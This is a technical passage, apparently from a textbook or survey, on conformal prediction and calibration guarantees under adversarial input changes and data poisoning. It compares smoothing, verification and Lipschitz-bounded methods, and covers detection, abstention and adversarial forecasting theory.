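Systems that learn from feedback have a similar weakness. The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès keeps the long-run error rate near its target for any sequence of inputs, but only reported errors count toward that rate. If an attacker makes half of all errors look like correct predictions, a system with a 10% target will settle at a true error rate of about 20%, while its recorded error rate is 10%.

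## Guarantees that hold against a limited attacker

Robust conformal prediction can restore the coverage guarantee when an attacker can change an input only by a limited amount. Engineers find an upper bound on how much such a change can raise a nonconformity score and add it to the acceptance threshold, so the method accepts more labels.

Suppose ordinary calibration at ε = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.62, and no score changes by more than 1 per unit of change in the input. An attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1 can raise a score by at most 0.1, so the system accepts scores up to 0.72.

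The proof uses the clean version of the attacked image, which the system never sees. That clean image is still exchangeable with the calibration images, so its true label scores at most 0.62 with a probability of at least 90%. Whenever it does, the true label of the attacked image scores at most 0.72 and stays in the set. In general, if no allowed change raises a score by more than $M$, the robust set is

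$$C_r(x')=\{y : S(x',y)\le q+M\},$$

where $x'$ is the image received and $q$ the ordinary threshold.

The system doesn't know which images are attacked, so it must use the higher threshold for all of them. A wrong label with a score of 0.68 on a clean image now enters the set. An attacker can also lower scores by up to 0.1, so under attack, the set can include wrong labels with clean scores up to 0.82. Most of the research therefore tries to find a smaller $M$ or a way to compute one with less computation.

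The best possible bound on an attacker's effect on the score is zero. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* aims for this by computing the score only from features of network traffic that the attacker can't affect, so the threshold doesn't need to be raised. Nobody has published how the features depend on one another, so the method uses data to identify those the attacker can't affect. If it misses a dependence, the guarantee fails. Leaving out features can also make the classifier less accurate and the prediction sets larger.

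The argument also works when something other than an attacker changes the scores. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies it to machines with controllers that engineers keep improving. Each update changes the machine's behavior and therefore its scores, so the method raises the threshold by a bound on the change in scores. It also uses a stricter significance level, as Vovk's correction for an unlucky calibration set does.

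### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the network's outputs. If two images are close together, their noisy copies come from nearly the same distribution, so any network's average outputs for the two images must be similar. In 2022, Gendler and co-authors used this property to build the first robust conformal method.

Let $s$ be a score between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed score and its bound are

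$$\tilde S(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb E[s(x+\Delta,y)]\bigr),\qquad |\tilde S(x',y)-\tilde S(x,y)|\le\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}{\sigma}.$$

The budget here is a Euclidean length. A common choice is to make $\sigma$ twice the budget, so that the smoothed score changes by at most 0.5. On the original scale, this raises a threshold of 0.62 to 0.79. More noise would make the increase smaller but the images harder to classify.

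In the first version of the method, Gendler and co-authors estimated the average over all possible noise from a finite number of noisy copies, because nobody can compute it exactly, but they did not allow for the error in that estimate. With 1,024 copies, for example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that, with 99.9% probability, the estimate is less than 0.058 too low.

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) restores the guarantee by adding a margin for the estimation error and calibrating for a coverage of $1-\varepsilon+2\beta$ instead of $1-\varepsilon$. Here $\beta$ is the probability that an estimate is off by more than the margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this means calibrating for 90.2%.

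The repaired method often returned every label, so Yan and colleagues proposed two ways to get smaller prediction sets. One transforms the scores after training, using their ranks in an additional set of labelled examples. The other takes the robust procedure into account while training the network.

Later methods get more information from the noisy copies. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their mean, which gives a tighter bound. Like the earlier methods, this method needed about 10,000 copies per image to produce acceptably small sets.

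In 2025, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 200 copies with BinCP, which uses a quantile of the noisy scores. For each copy, the method only has to check whether the label's score is within a threshold. If a share $p$ of the clean image's copies pass, then after an attack with budget $r$ the share is at least

$$c(p)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

With $r/\sigma=0.5$, a share of 80% can fall to 63% but no lower. A system that requires 80% during calibration can therefore accept a label for an attacked image when 63% of the image's copies pass, plus a margin because the share is estimated from a finite number of copies.

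### One noisy copy

Even with 200 copies, the network must run 200 times per image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which reduces this to one run. RCP1 adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter significance level $\varepsilon'$.

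The proof has three steps:

1. Independent noise doesn't break exchangeability, so the sets for clean images have coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon'$ after the noise is added.
2. For one particular image and threshold, let $\beta$ be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. An attack within the budget can't reduce this below $c(\beta)$.
3. The function $c$ is convex, so the average of $c(\beta)$ over all images is at least $c$ of the average $\beta$, which is at least $c(1-\varepsilon')$.

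To see the effect of convexity, suppose half the images have a $\beta$ of 80% and the other half 100%, and let $r/\sigma$ be 0.5. After the worst attack, the two halves have coverage of at least 63% and 100%, an average of about 82%. If every image had a $\beta$ of 90%, the minimum would be 78%. The guarantee uses the lower figure, so it holds however coverage varies between images.

For 90% coverage under attack, the engineers choose $\varepsilon'$ so that $c(1-\varepsilon')=0.9$. With $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this gives $\varepsilon'=0.037$, so they calibrate for 96.3% on clean images. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and a 90% target, the average sets contained the following numbers of labels, out of ten:

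| Euclidean budget | Noise σ = 0.25 | Noise σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.16 | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| 0.18 | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 4.18 | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

Less noise works better for small budgets because the network classifies the images more accurately. For larger budgets, the stricter calibration level matters more. The sudden jumps to ten labels probably come from the small calibration set of about 205 images. At a budget of 0.75 with σ = 0.5, the required $\varepsilon'$ is 0.0027, below the smallest possible p-value of 1/206, so every label stays in the set. About 370 calibration images would have been enough to exclude some labels.

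RCP1 produced sets about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a large vision transformer, RCP1 took about 2 minutes and 46 seconds, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost six hours.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. With the earlier smoothing methods, if the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, the robust set still contains it after any allowed attack, apart from a small chance of estimation error. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could choose a change that breaks coverage, so the system has to draw new noise after it receives the image. An attacker who can submit the same altered image repeatedly may also get a favourable draw eventually. RCP1's sets for a single image vary more from draw to draw than BinCP's do.

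Sets that are small on average can also be too large for a monitor that accepts only single labels. On ImageNet with a ResNet and a budget of 0.06, sets contained an average of 14.0 of the 1,000 labels, but only 13.9% of sets contained at most one label. The monitor would raise an alarm for about 86% of images, even without an attack.

### Checking whether an attack could change the answer

Sometimes a system needs only the top label and a yes-or-no answer on whether an attack could have changed it. Randomised smoothing can provide this too, by certifying that the label is the same everywhere within the attacker's budget. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of that computation with a quick test. A simple version approves a prediction if the top probability for one noisy copy of the input is high enough. They calibrate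 the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their label.

They tested this on ImageNet with a Euclidean budget of 0.14 and an allowed false-approval rate of 5%:

| Method | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

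The faster test takes one run, and determining the label by majority vote takes another 50, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39. The 5% limit applies to all inputs, not just those with approved labels, so an attack could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved labels.

A stable label can also be wrong. The full certificate held for 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so a fifth of the certified labels were wrong. This kind of certificate therefore can't replace a confidence level.

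### Formal verification

Smoothing works with any network, but the noise it adds reduces accuracy somewhat. A verifier instead examines the network's weights and computes bounds on its outputs for every input within the budget. The simplest verifiers track an interval for each neuron, but these intervals are often too wide. For example, if a neuron subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers track some of the relations between neurons, but the excess width still grows from layer to layer.

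In 2024, Jeary and co-authors introduced VRCP, a robust conformal method based on verification. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of it, one of which calibrates in the ordinary way. That version then runs the verifier on the region around each new input and keeps every label whose lowest possible score there is within the threshold. Running the verifier for every input makes each prediction slow.

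The other version runs the verifier around the calibration examples. It replaces each calibration score with the highest score that an attack could produce and computes the threshold from these worst-case scores. The worst-case score of a new example is exchangeable with them, and an actual attack can't push the example's score above its worst-case score. After calibration, predictions take no longer than usual.

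Both versions support several norms, and their bounds hold with certainty because they involve no sampling. But they scale poorly, because the computation needed for verification grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, and the bounds for deep networks become too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues could not apply VRCP to ImageNet.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Engineers can avoid verification by building a network whose outputs can't change much when its inputs change slightly. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid $L$, but for an ordinary network it is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers that each at most double distances give a constant of 1,024, even if the network never stretches the distance between real inputs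 by nearly that much. Engineers can instead constrain the weights during training so that every layer has a constant of 1.

Massena and colleagues use such networks in their method, lip-rcp. Their score passes the logit $f(x)_y$ of the proposed label through a sigmoid function with temperature $T$ and offset $b$:

$$S(x,y)=1-\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f(x)_y-b}{T}\right),\qquad M=\frac{L\,r}{4T}.$$

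The sigmoid's steepest slope is one quarter, which explains the 4 in the bound. With $L=1$, $T=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, $M$ is 0.1, as in the opening example with thresholds of 0.62 and 0.72. The bound is the same for every image, so the system computes the new threshold once and then runs as fast as ordinary conformal prediction.

An ordinary softmax score depends on all the logits, so to be safe, the method has to assume that an attack could raise one logit and lower all the others at once. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, this gave an average of 2.38 labels, compared with 1.72 for the sigmoid score. On an ordinary network without a robustness requirement, the softmax score was slightly better, with an average of 1.09 labels compared with 1.14 for the sigmoid score.

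Constraining the weights slowed training by about 10% to 20% in a timing test and may also lower accuracy. One of the CIFAR-10 networks used by Massena and colleagues classified 72.6% of validation images correctly, while the transformer that Zargarbashi and colleagues used with noise classified 97.9% of clean images correctly. The method also covers only Euclidean budgets, and attention layers in transformers are generally not Lipschitz.

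### Comparing the methods on one network

Most published comparisons give each method a different network, which makes it hard to separate the method's effect from the network's. Massena and colleagues also ran three methods on the same Lipschitz-bounded network, with 10.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. CAS is the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, run here with 1,024 noisy copies.

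| Method | Euclidean budget | Coverage | Average set size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS (smoothing) | 0.03 | 94.6% | 2.30 | 2,615 s |
| lip-rcp (Lipschitz) | 0.03 | 92.8% | 1.89 | 10 s |
| VRCP (verification) | 0.03 | – | – | ran out of memory |

The Lipschitz method gave smaller sets and was about 260 times faster. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the network was designed for Lipschitz bounds and nobody tuned the amount of noise for CAS.

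On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02 and a 90% target, lip-rcp returned an average of 111 labels out of 1,000 in 12 milliseconds per image. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took almost 8 seconds. This result is weaker evidence against smoothing because CAS ran on a different network, which had not been trained with noise. A set of 111 labels is of little use to most systems.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report smaller prediction sets for RCP1 than for both verification and Lipschitz bounds at small budgets on CIFAR-10. However, they used a transformer for RCP1 and compared it with published results for other networks, so the comparison doesn't show which bound is tighter. It may still help a user choose a complete system, since smoothing works with the most accurate networks available.

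### How far ordinary coverage can fall

If robust sets are too large, engineers can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how much coverage an attack could remove. To do this, they count the labelled examples whose true label scores at most $q-M$ before the attack. These examples must come from outside the calibration set, because $q$ depends on the calibration scores. Massena and colleagues found that Gendler and co-authors had invalidated a bound of this kind by reusing the calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* repeated the mistake.

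Massena and colleagues' corrected version uses $m$ separate examples and a Clopper–Pearson limit. They set the total failure probability at 0.0001. If 4,250 of 5,000 examples (85%) keep their true label at some budget, the guaranteed coverage is about 82%.

The limits hold with that one failure probability for every budget at once and for any method of attack. An engineer can therefore plot guaranteed coverage against the budget and see where coverage becomes unacceptable, without choosing a budget in advance. Coverage at a given budget can change by at most $1/m$ before the next point that the proof checks, so the appendix subtracts $1/m$ from the lower limit. The main theorem omits this term, which is only 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 examples.

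An engineer can use this audit to learn how far a set's coverage might fall under the worst allowed attack, for instance from 90% to 82%, and then decide whether that is good enough. The audit doesn't improve coverage.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

A simpler defence is to attack the calibration images and compute an ordinary threshold from the results. This keeps the usual guarantee if the attacker in operation uses the same method at the same strength. But another attacker may find a change of the same strength that raises the score more. Verification and Lipschitz bounds cover every change up to that strength.

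Qian and Xing study what happens when the two strengths differ. Their first theorem estimates the difference between actual and target coverage. It implies that a stronger calibration attack raises coverage under a given test attack. The second theorem gives a range of test strengths for which coverage stays within $\beta$ of the target. The width of this range is

$$\frac{\beta}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,g(q)},$$

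where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ measures how quickly the true label's probability changes with the input, and $g(q)$ measures how many examples lie close to the threshold. A stronger calibration attack moves the range to higher test strengths but doesn't widen it.

Both theorems assume that the network's probabilities and their density are smooth, and that attacks follow the gradient and have very small strength. The results are approximations that ignore higher-order terms, so they don't guarantee a particular coverage for an attack of finite strength. They also depend on the gradient at the test input, which differs from image to image.

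The experiments use attacks limited by the maximum norm, while the proofs assume attacks limited by the Euclidean norm. Qian and Xing also report that the acceptable range became wider with a stronger calibration attack, although under the theorem its width should stay the same.

According to the paper's third theorem, adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, gives smaller sets, assuming that wrong labels share the remaining probability symmetrically and that training improves accuracy under attack. The printed proof is invalid. For $K$ labels, it bounds the number of wrong labels in a set by $(K-1)(1-t)^{K-2}$, where $t$ is a ratio that adversarial training is supposed to lower, but this bound gets larger as $t$ falls. Even a smaller upper bound wouldn't prove that the sets are smaller. In the experiments, however, adversarial training did give much smaller sets.

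Bao and colleagues train the network directly to produce small prediction sets. They split the training data into one part for ensuring coverage and another for reducing set size. They train on images altered by their own attack on set size. Such training can make any of the robust methods more useful, but the coverage guarantee still has to come from calibration.

### Certified calibration

A system that uses calibrated probabilities instead of prediction sets needs a bound on its worst calibration error under attack. Emde and co-authors call this certified calibration. The bound starts from a certificate that an attack can't change the label and from limits on how far the attack can move the confidence.

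It might seem that if no confidence can change by more than 0.05, the calibration error can't rise by more than 0.05 either. This is wrong. Suppose a network gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80 of them right, so the calibration error is zero. An attacker lowers the confidence of the 80 correct predictions to 0.75 and raises that of the 20 wrong ones to 0.85. If the two groups fall into different bins, the expected calibration error is

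$$0.8\times|1-0.75|+0.2\times|0-0.85|=0.37 .$$

Finding the worst case is difficult because the attacker can choose which predictions to move into which bin, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The worst case is easier to find for the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The worst attack lowers the confidence of every correct prediction as far as possible and raises that of every wrong one. In the example, this increases the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.19.

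### Protection against poisoned examples

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who tampers with a limited number of stored examples. Altered training data alone doesn't break the coverage guarantee, but it can change which labels a particular prediction set contains.

Scholten and Günnemann's *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* limits this effect by training several networks on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. Suppose there are 50 networks, and a label's score is the share of networks that don't vote for it. Three poisoned examples can affect at most three networks, so no score changes by more than 0.06. At worst, a label's score could rise by 0.06 while the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, fall by 0.06. Raising the threshold by 0.12 therefore keeps every label that the unpoisoned system would have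 returned. However, each network learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

Engineers can also split the calibration set into parts, compute a prediction set from each part and return the labels that appear in more than half of these sets. A few poisoned examples then affect only a few of the sets. If each set misses the true label with probability ε, the combined set misses it with probability at most 2ε, so each part needs a stricter significance level and enough examples to support it.

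Lipschitz bounds make protection of the calibration set cheaper when the attacker can only alter the images slightly. Massena and colleagues computed the threshold that protects against changes of Euclidean length 0.25 to a limited number of 4,750 calibration images:

| Altered calibration images | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.07 |
| 6 | 89.8% | 2.07 |
| 50 | 90.9% | 2.19 |

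The sets hardly grew, which is unsurprising, since even an attacker who could set 50 of the 4,750 scores freely could lower average coverage by only 1.1 percentage points. The Lipschitz bound doesn't cover label changes, because replacing one label with another can change the score abruptly. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* handles label changes by computing how far swapped scores could move the threshold.

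### The norm and the budget

Every guarantee against altered inputs depends on which changes the engineers assume an attacker can make. For images, they usually specify a norm and a budget. For text, they might specify a number of inserted words. The system then has to consider every version of the received text with that many words deleted, since one of them is the original. For network traffic, they might list the features that the sender controls.

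The budgets in this research are small. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change 58 of them by one brightness step out of 255, or one number by about 7.7 steps. A budget of 0.25 allows slightly more than one step in every number. An attack that changes every number by the usual 8 steps has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than twice the largest budget in the RCP1 table, at which the sets already contained all ten labels.

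Raising the budget to 1.74 would therefore not help with that configuration, because every set would contain every label, even though the guarantee would hold. In Qian and Xing's preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, the smoothing method of Gendler and co-authors failed to keep its target coverage under an 8-step attack.

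## What can be promised when the attacker has no set limit

A perturbation budget makes proofs possible, but many attackers have no reason to stay within one. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spammers who get explicit images past automatic filters by placing a large coloured rectangle over them.

Some guarantees hold for inputs of any kind, but instead of a limit on the attacker they need something else, such as a batch of test inputs seen in advance or the correct answer after every prediction. A detector that only has to raise an alarm does little to avoid the problem, because recognising an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked image correctly.

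### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input, such as a conformal monitor that accepts an input only when its prediction set contains exactly one label. It is robust for an image at distance $r$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within that distance. A classifier that can't reject must classify every altered version correctly to be robust.

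Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector which is robust at distance $r$ for 90% of images yields a classifier which is robust at distance $r/2$ for at least 90%. The classifier has two steps:

1. Run the detector on the image received. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $r/2$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

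Suppose the detector is robust for the clean image $x$, and an attacker changes $x$ to $x'$, at most $r/2$ away. If the detector accepts $x'$, its label is correct. Otherwise the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x''$ first, but

$$d(x,x'')\le d(x,x')+d(x',x'')\le \frac r2+\frac r2=r,$$

so the detector labels $x''$ correctly too.

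Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Tramèr also proves the converse. If a classifier is robust at $r/2$, then a detector that rejects any image with a differently classified image within $r/2$ is robust at $r$. The proof uses a point halfway between the clean and the attacked image. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but some metrics have no such halfway points. These points exist under the usual norms as long as pixel values are continuous.

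If we ignore computing time, a claim that a detector withstands changes of 8 brightness steps is therefore as strong as a claim that a classifier withstands 4. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger ones.

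The 2021 records are out of date, but anyone can repeat the comparison with current ones. If a paper reports only separate error rates, adding them gives a cautious estimate of the total error. Another CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, rejected 20% of them and missed 19% of attacks at a distance of 4.0. Its claimed robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%, while the best known classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2.0.

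### Computing time

The second step of the construction is impractical. With a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 4 brightness steps, each of the image's 3,072 numbers can take 9 values, so the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr's theorem rules out a good detector only where even a classifier with unlimited computing time would fail.

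Tramèr still thinks strong claims for detectors deserve suspicion, because nobody has found a way to use extra computing to make classifiers much more robust. The obstacle seems to be a lack of data, since adversarially trained models already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 *training* image correctly and make their errors on new images. The construction needs no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr presents this as evidence and leaves the question open.

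The theorem also doesn't cover stickers. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This measure is not a metric because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof uses.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task where a defender that does extra computing after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is generative, meaning one question can have many valid answers. The result makes Tramèr's suspicion somewhat less compelling in general, but doesn't settle whether it holds for image classifiers.

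Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either an attack that fools all much smaller defenders or a defence against all much smaller attackers. "Much smaller" means having less than about the square root of the other side's computing resources, so for a party with a trillion operations, the result covers only opponents with fewer than about a million. The defence may also be weak. With one choice of constants, it counts as successful if it answers 46% of the attacker's questions correctly, or if it flags them at a rate that differs from normal by only 0.1 percentage points.

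### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the distance limit. The learner first fits a rule $h$ to $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows $h$ and the algorithm then takes $n$ normal test inputs and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner sees the whole altered test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject.

The learner has to see the test set before it decides which inputs to reject. If it fixed its rejections in advance, an attacker could find one image that the learner accepts but mislabels, and send it over and over. Thousands of near-identical copies in a test set are suspicious, even though a single copy looks normal.

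The method, called Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension $d$, the measure of richness used earlier for groups of inputs. It searches the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected. It then rejects every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and repeats both steps until no such $c$ remains.

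The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, since $h$ fits them perfectly. If $h$ accepted and misclassified more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, the true rule would be a suitable $c$, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The bound on rejections uses the normal test inputs as they were before the attack. Each round rejects more than a share $\tau$ of the altered test set, so there are fewer than $1/\tau$ rounds, and the accepted region depends on only a limited number of rules from the class. The region contains every training example. Normal test inputs come from the same source, so a region that rejected many of them would probably have rejected some training examples too. A class with small $d$ offers few enough regions to make an unlucky exception unlikely. With probability $1-\delta$, the errors and the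 rejections of normal inputs are each at most

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=10$, 100,000 training examples, as many test inputs and $\delta=0.05$, this is 5.9%. With 10 million of each, it falls to 0.7%. Without an attacker, the error of ordinary learning shrinks faster, roughly as $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate is unavoidable for some classes, and that large numbers of both training examples and test inputs are necessary.

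The 5.9% is a share of all test inputs, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be much higher, as with a conformal monitor.

An experiment with handwritten letters illustrates the attack by repetition. The attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy. SelectiveNet, which learns what to reject from normal data alone, had a reported error rate of 76.8%, and 0.02% on normal letters. The 76.8% apparently refers to the copies, since the other half of the test set was normal. Goldwasser and colleagues then trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected the images that clearly came from the test set. At a suitable threshold, this made few errors and rejected few normal letters. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because the experiment used a simplified, one-round version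 of their method.

### Large networks and single inputs

The guarantee does not carry over to a network that reads road signs from a moving car. A large network can often fit its training images even when the labels are random, which suggests that its VC dimension is at least $n$. If so, the bound is above 100%. Rejectron would also reject the whole test set, because the class would contain a network that agrees with $h$ on all the training images and disagrees with it on every test image.

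The theorem also requires some rule in the class to be perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$ on both training and test data, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=1\%$, this bound is 3.5%.

Finally, the car can't wait for a batch of test images. In the harshest version of the problem, an opponent chooses the inputs one at a time, and the learner gets the true label after each answer. No learner can then keep both errors and rejections low, even when the task is only to learn an interval on a line. The opponent can keep choosing points between the known positive and negative examples, where both labels are still possible, so the learner must keep rejecting or risking an error. Abstention suits tasks such as a daily check of uploaded images, where a late rejection is still useful.

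*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) considers attackers with a set limit and combines abstention with test inputs known in advance. It uses Tramèr's construction to show that this combination reduces the number of training examples needed for robust learning.

### Forecasting against an opponent

A system that is told the correct answer after each prediction can aim for calibration instead. For example, a forecaster might announce a probability of rain every day while an opponent controls the weather. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and similarly for every other forecast. For an assurance measure, "rain" means that the network's prediction was right.

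A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't achieve this against every opponent. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proves it in one page. The opponent works out today's forecast $p$ and makes it rain with probability

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}p+\tfrac12 & \text{if } p\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1-p & \text{if } p>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

It then rains on 80% of days with a 30% forecast and on 10% of days with a 90% forecast. No value of $p$ satisfies $f(p)=p$, so any forecast the forecaster keeps using is wrong in the long run.

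Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run by randomising. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose today's weather before seeing today's random draw.

In a later survey, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a short proof for a fixed number of days and a forecaster who may use only the forecasts $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. If the opponent has to reveal its strategy first, including the probabilities it uses but not the outcomes of its random draws, the forecaster can calculate each day's true chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over many days, the observed frequencies will be close to the forecasts. The game is finite and one side's loss is the other's gain, so by the minimax theorem it doesn't matter which side reveals its random strategy first. The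 forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does as well against every opponent. The proof shows that this strategy exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

The random draw must stay secret, because an opponent who sees it can defeat even a randomising forecaster, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. They avoid this problem by letting the forecaster announce a narrow interval, such as 50% to 51%, and scoring only the endpoint closer to the outcome. The forecaster then needs no randomness, and its average error over $T$ days shrinks as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

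### How fast the error can shrink

The usual measure adds up, over all forecast values, the difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts implied. If there were 100 forecasts of 30% and it rained on 34 of those days, they contribute 4. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total over $T$ days at order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million days, or an average of 1% per forecast.

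The $T^{2/3}$ rate was the best known until 2025, when Dagan and co-authors improved the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that also beats the old rate. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.66294. Over a million days, this lowers the error bound from 10,000 to about 9,500, again ignoring constants. The best known lower bound, $T^{0.54389}$, corresponds to about 1,800, so a much better method may still exist.

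Oakes's result depends on treating forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% as entirely separate. Suppose a forecaster uses the two equally often, and it always rains after the first and never after the second. By the usual measure, both forecasts are badly wrong. But someone who groups them together sees rain on half the days, as expected.

Smooth calibration error allows for this by giving nearby forecasts similar weight. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that the lowest achievable total error over $T$ forecasts is of order $\sqrt T$. They also cite a 2025 forecaster that uses no randomness and, on any sequence, stays within a total distance of $2\sqrt T+1$ of perfectly calibrated forecasts. Over a million daily forecasts, changing each by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average would make them perfectly calibrated. This largely removes Oakes's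 objection for a system that responds gradually to confidence, but the objection still applies to a car that brakes whenever confidence falls below 50%.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose that it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0% and 100% in turn. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates them. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast:

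| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the first, who resembles the sign reader that reports 96.5% for every image. Similarly, useless prediction sets can satisfy the long-run bound of adaptive conformal inference.

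Stricter tests of calibration don't solve this. Checking odd and even days separately would expose the constant forecast here, but not if two rainy days always alternated with two dry ones. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Sandroni that covers every test with a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass the test with at least 95% probability, someone who knows nothing about the weather can too, whatever the weather does. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

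Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead. Their simple procedure removes the calibration error from another forecaster's predictions while keeping the useful distinctions between days. Given the forecasts of 10% and 90%, it would learn from the record to replace them with 0% and 100%. A constant forecast of 50% makes no distinctions between days, so the procedure has none to keep.

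## Confidence levels for language models

A road-sign classifier chooses from 43 labels, but a language model can answer a question in an unlimited number of ways. Nobody can compute a p-value for every possible answer, and the set of answers that pass would be far too large to read.

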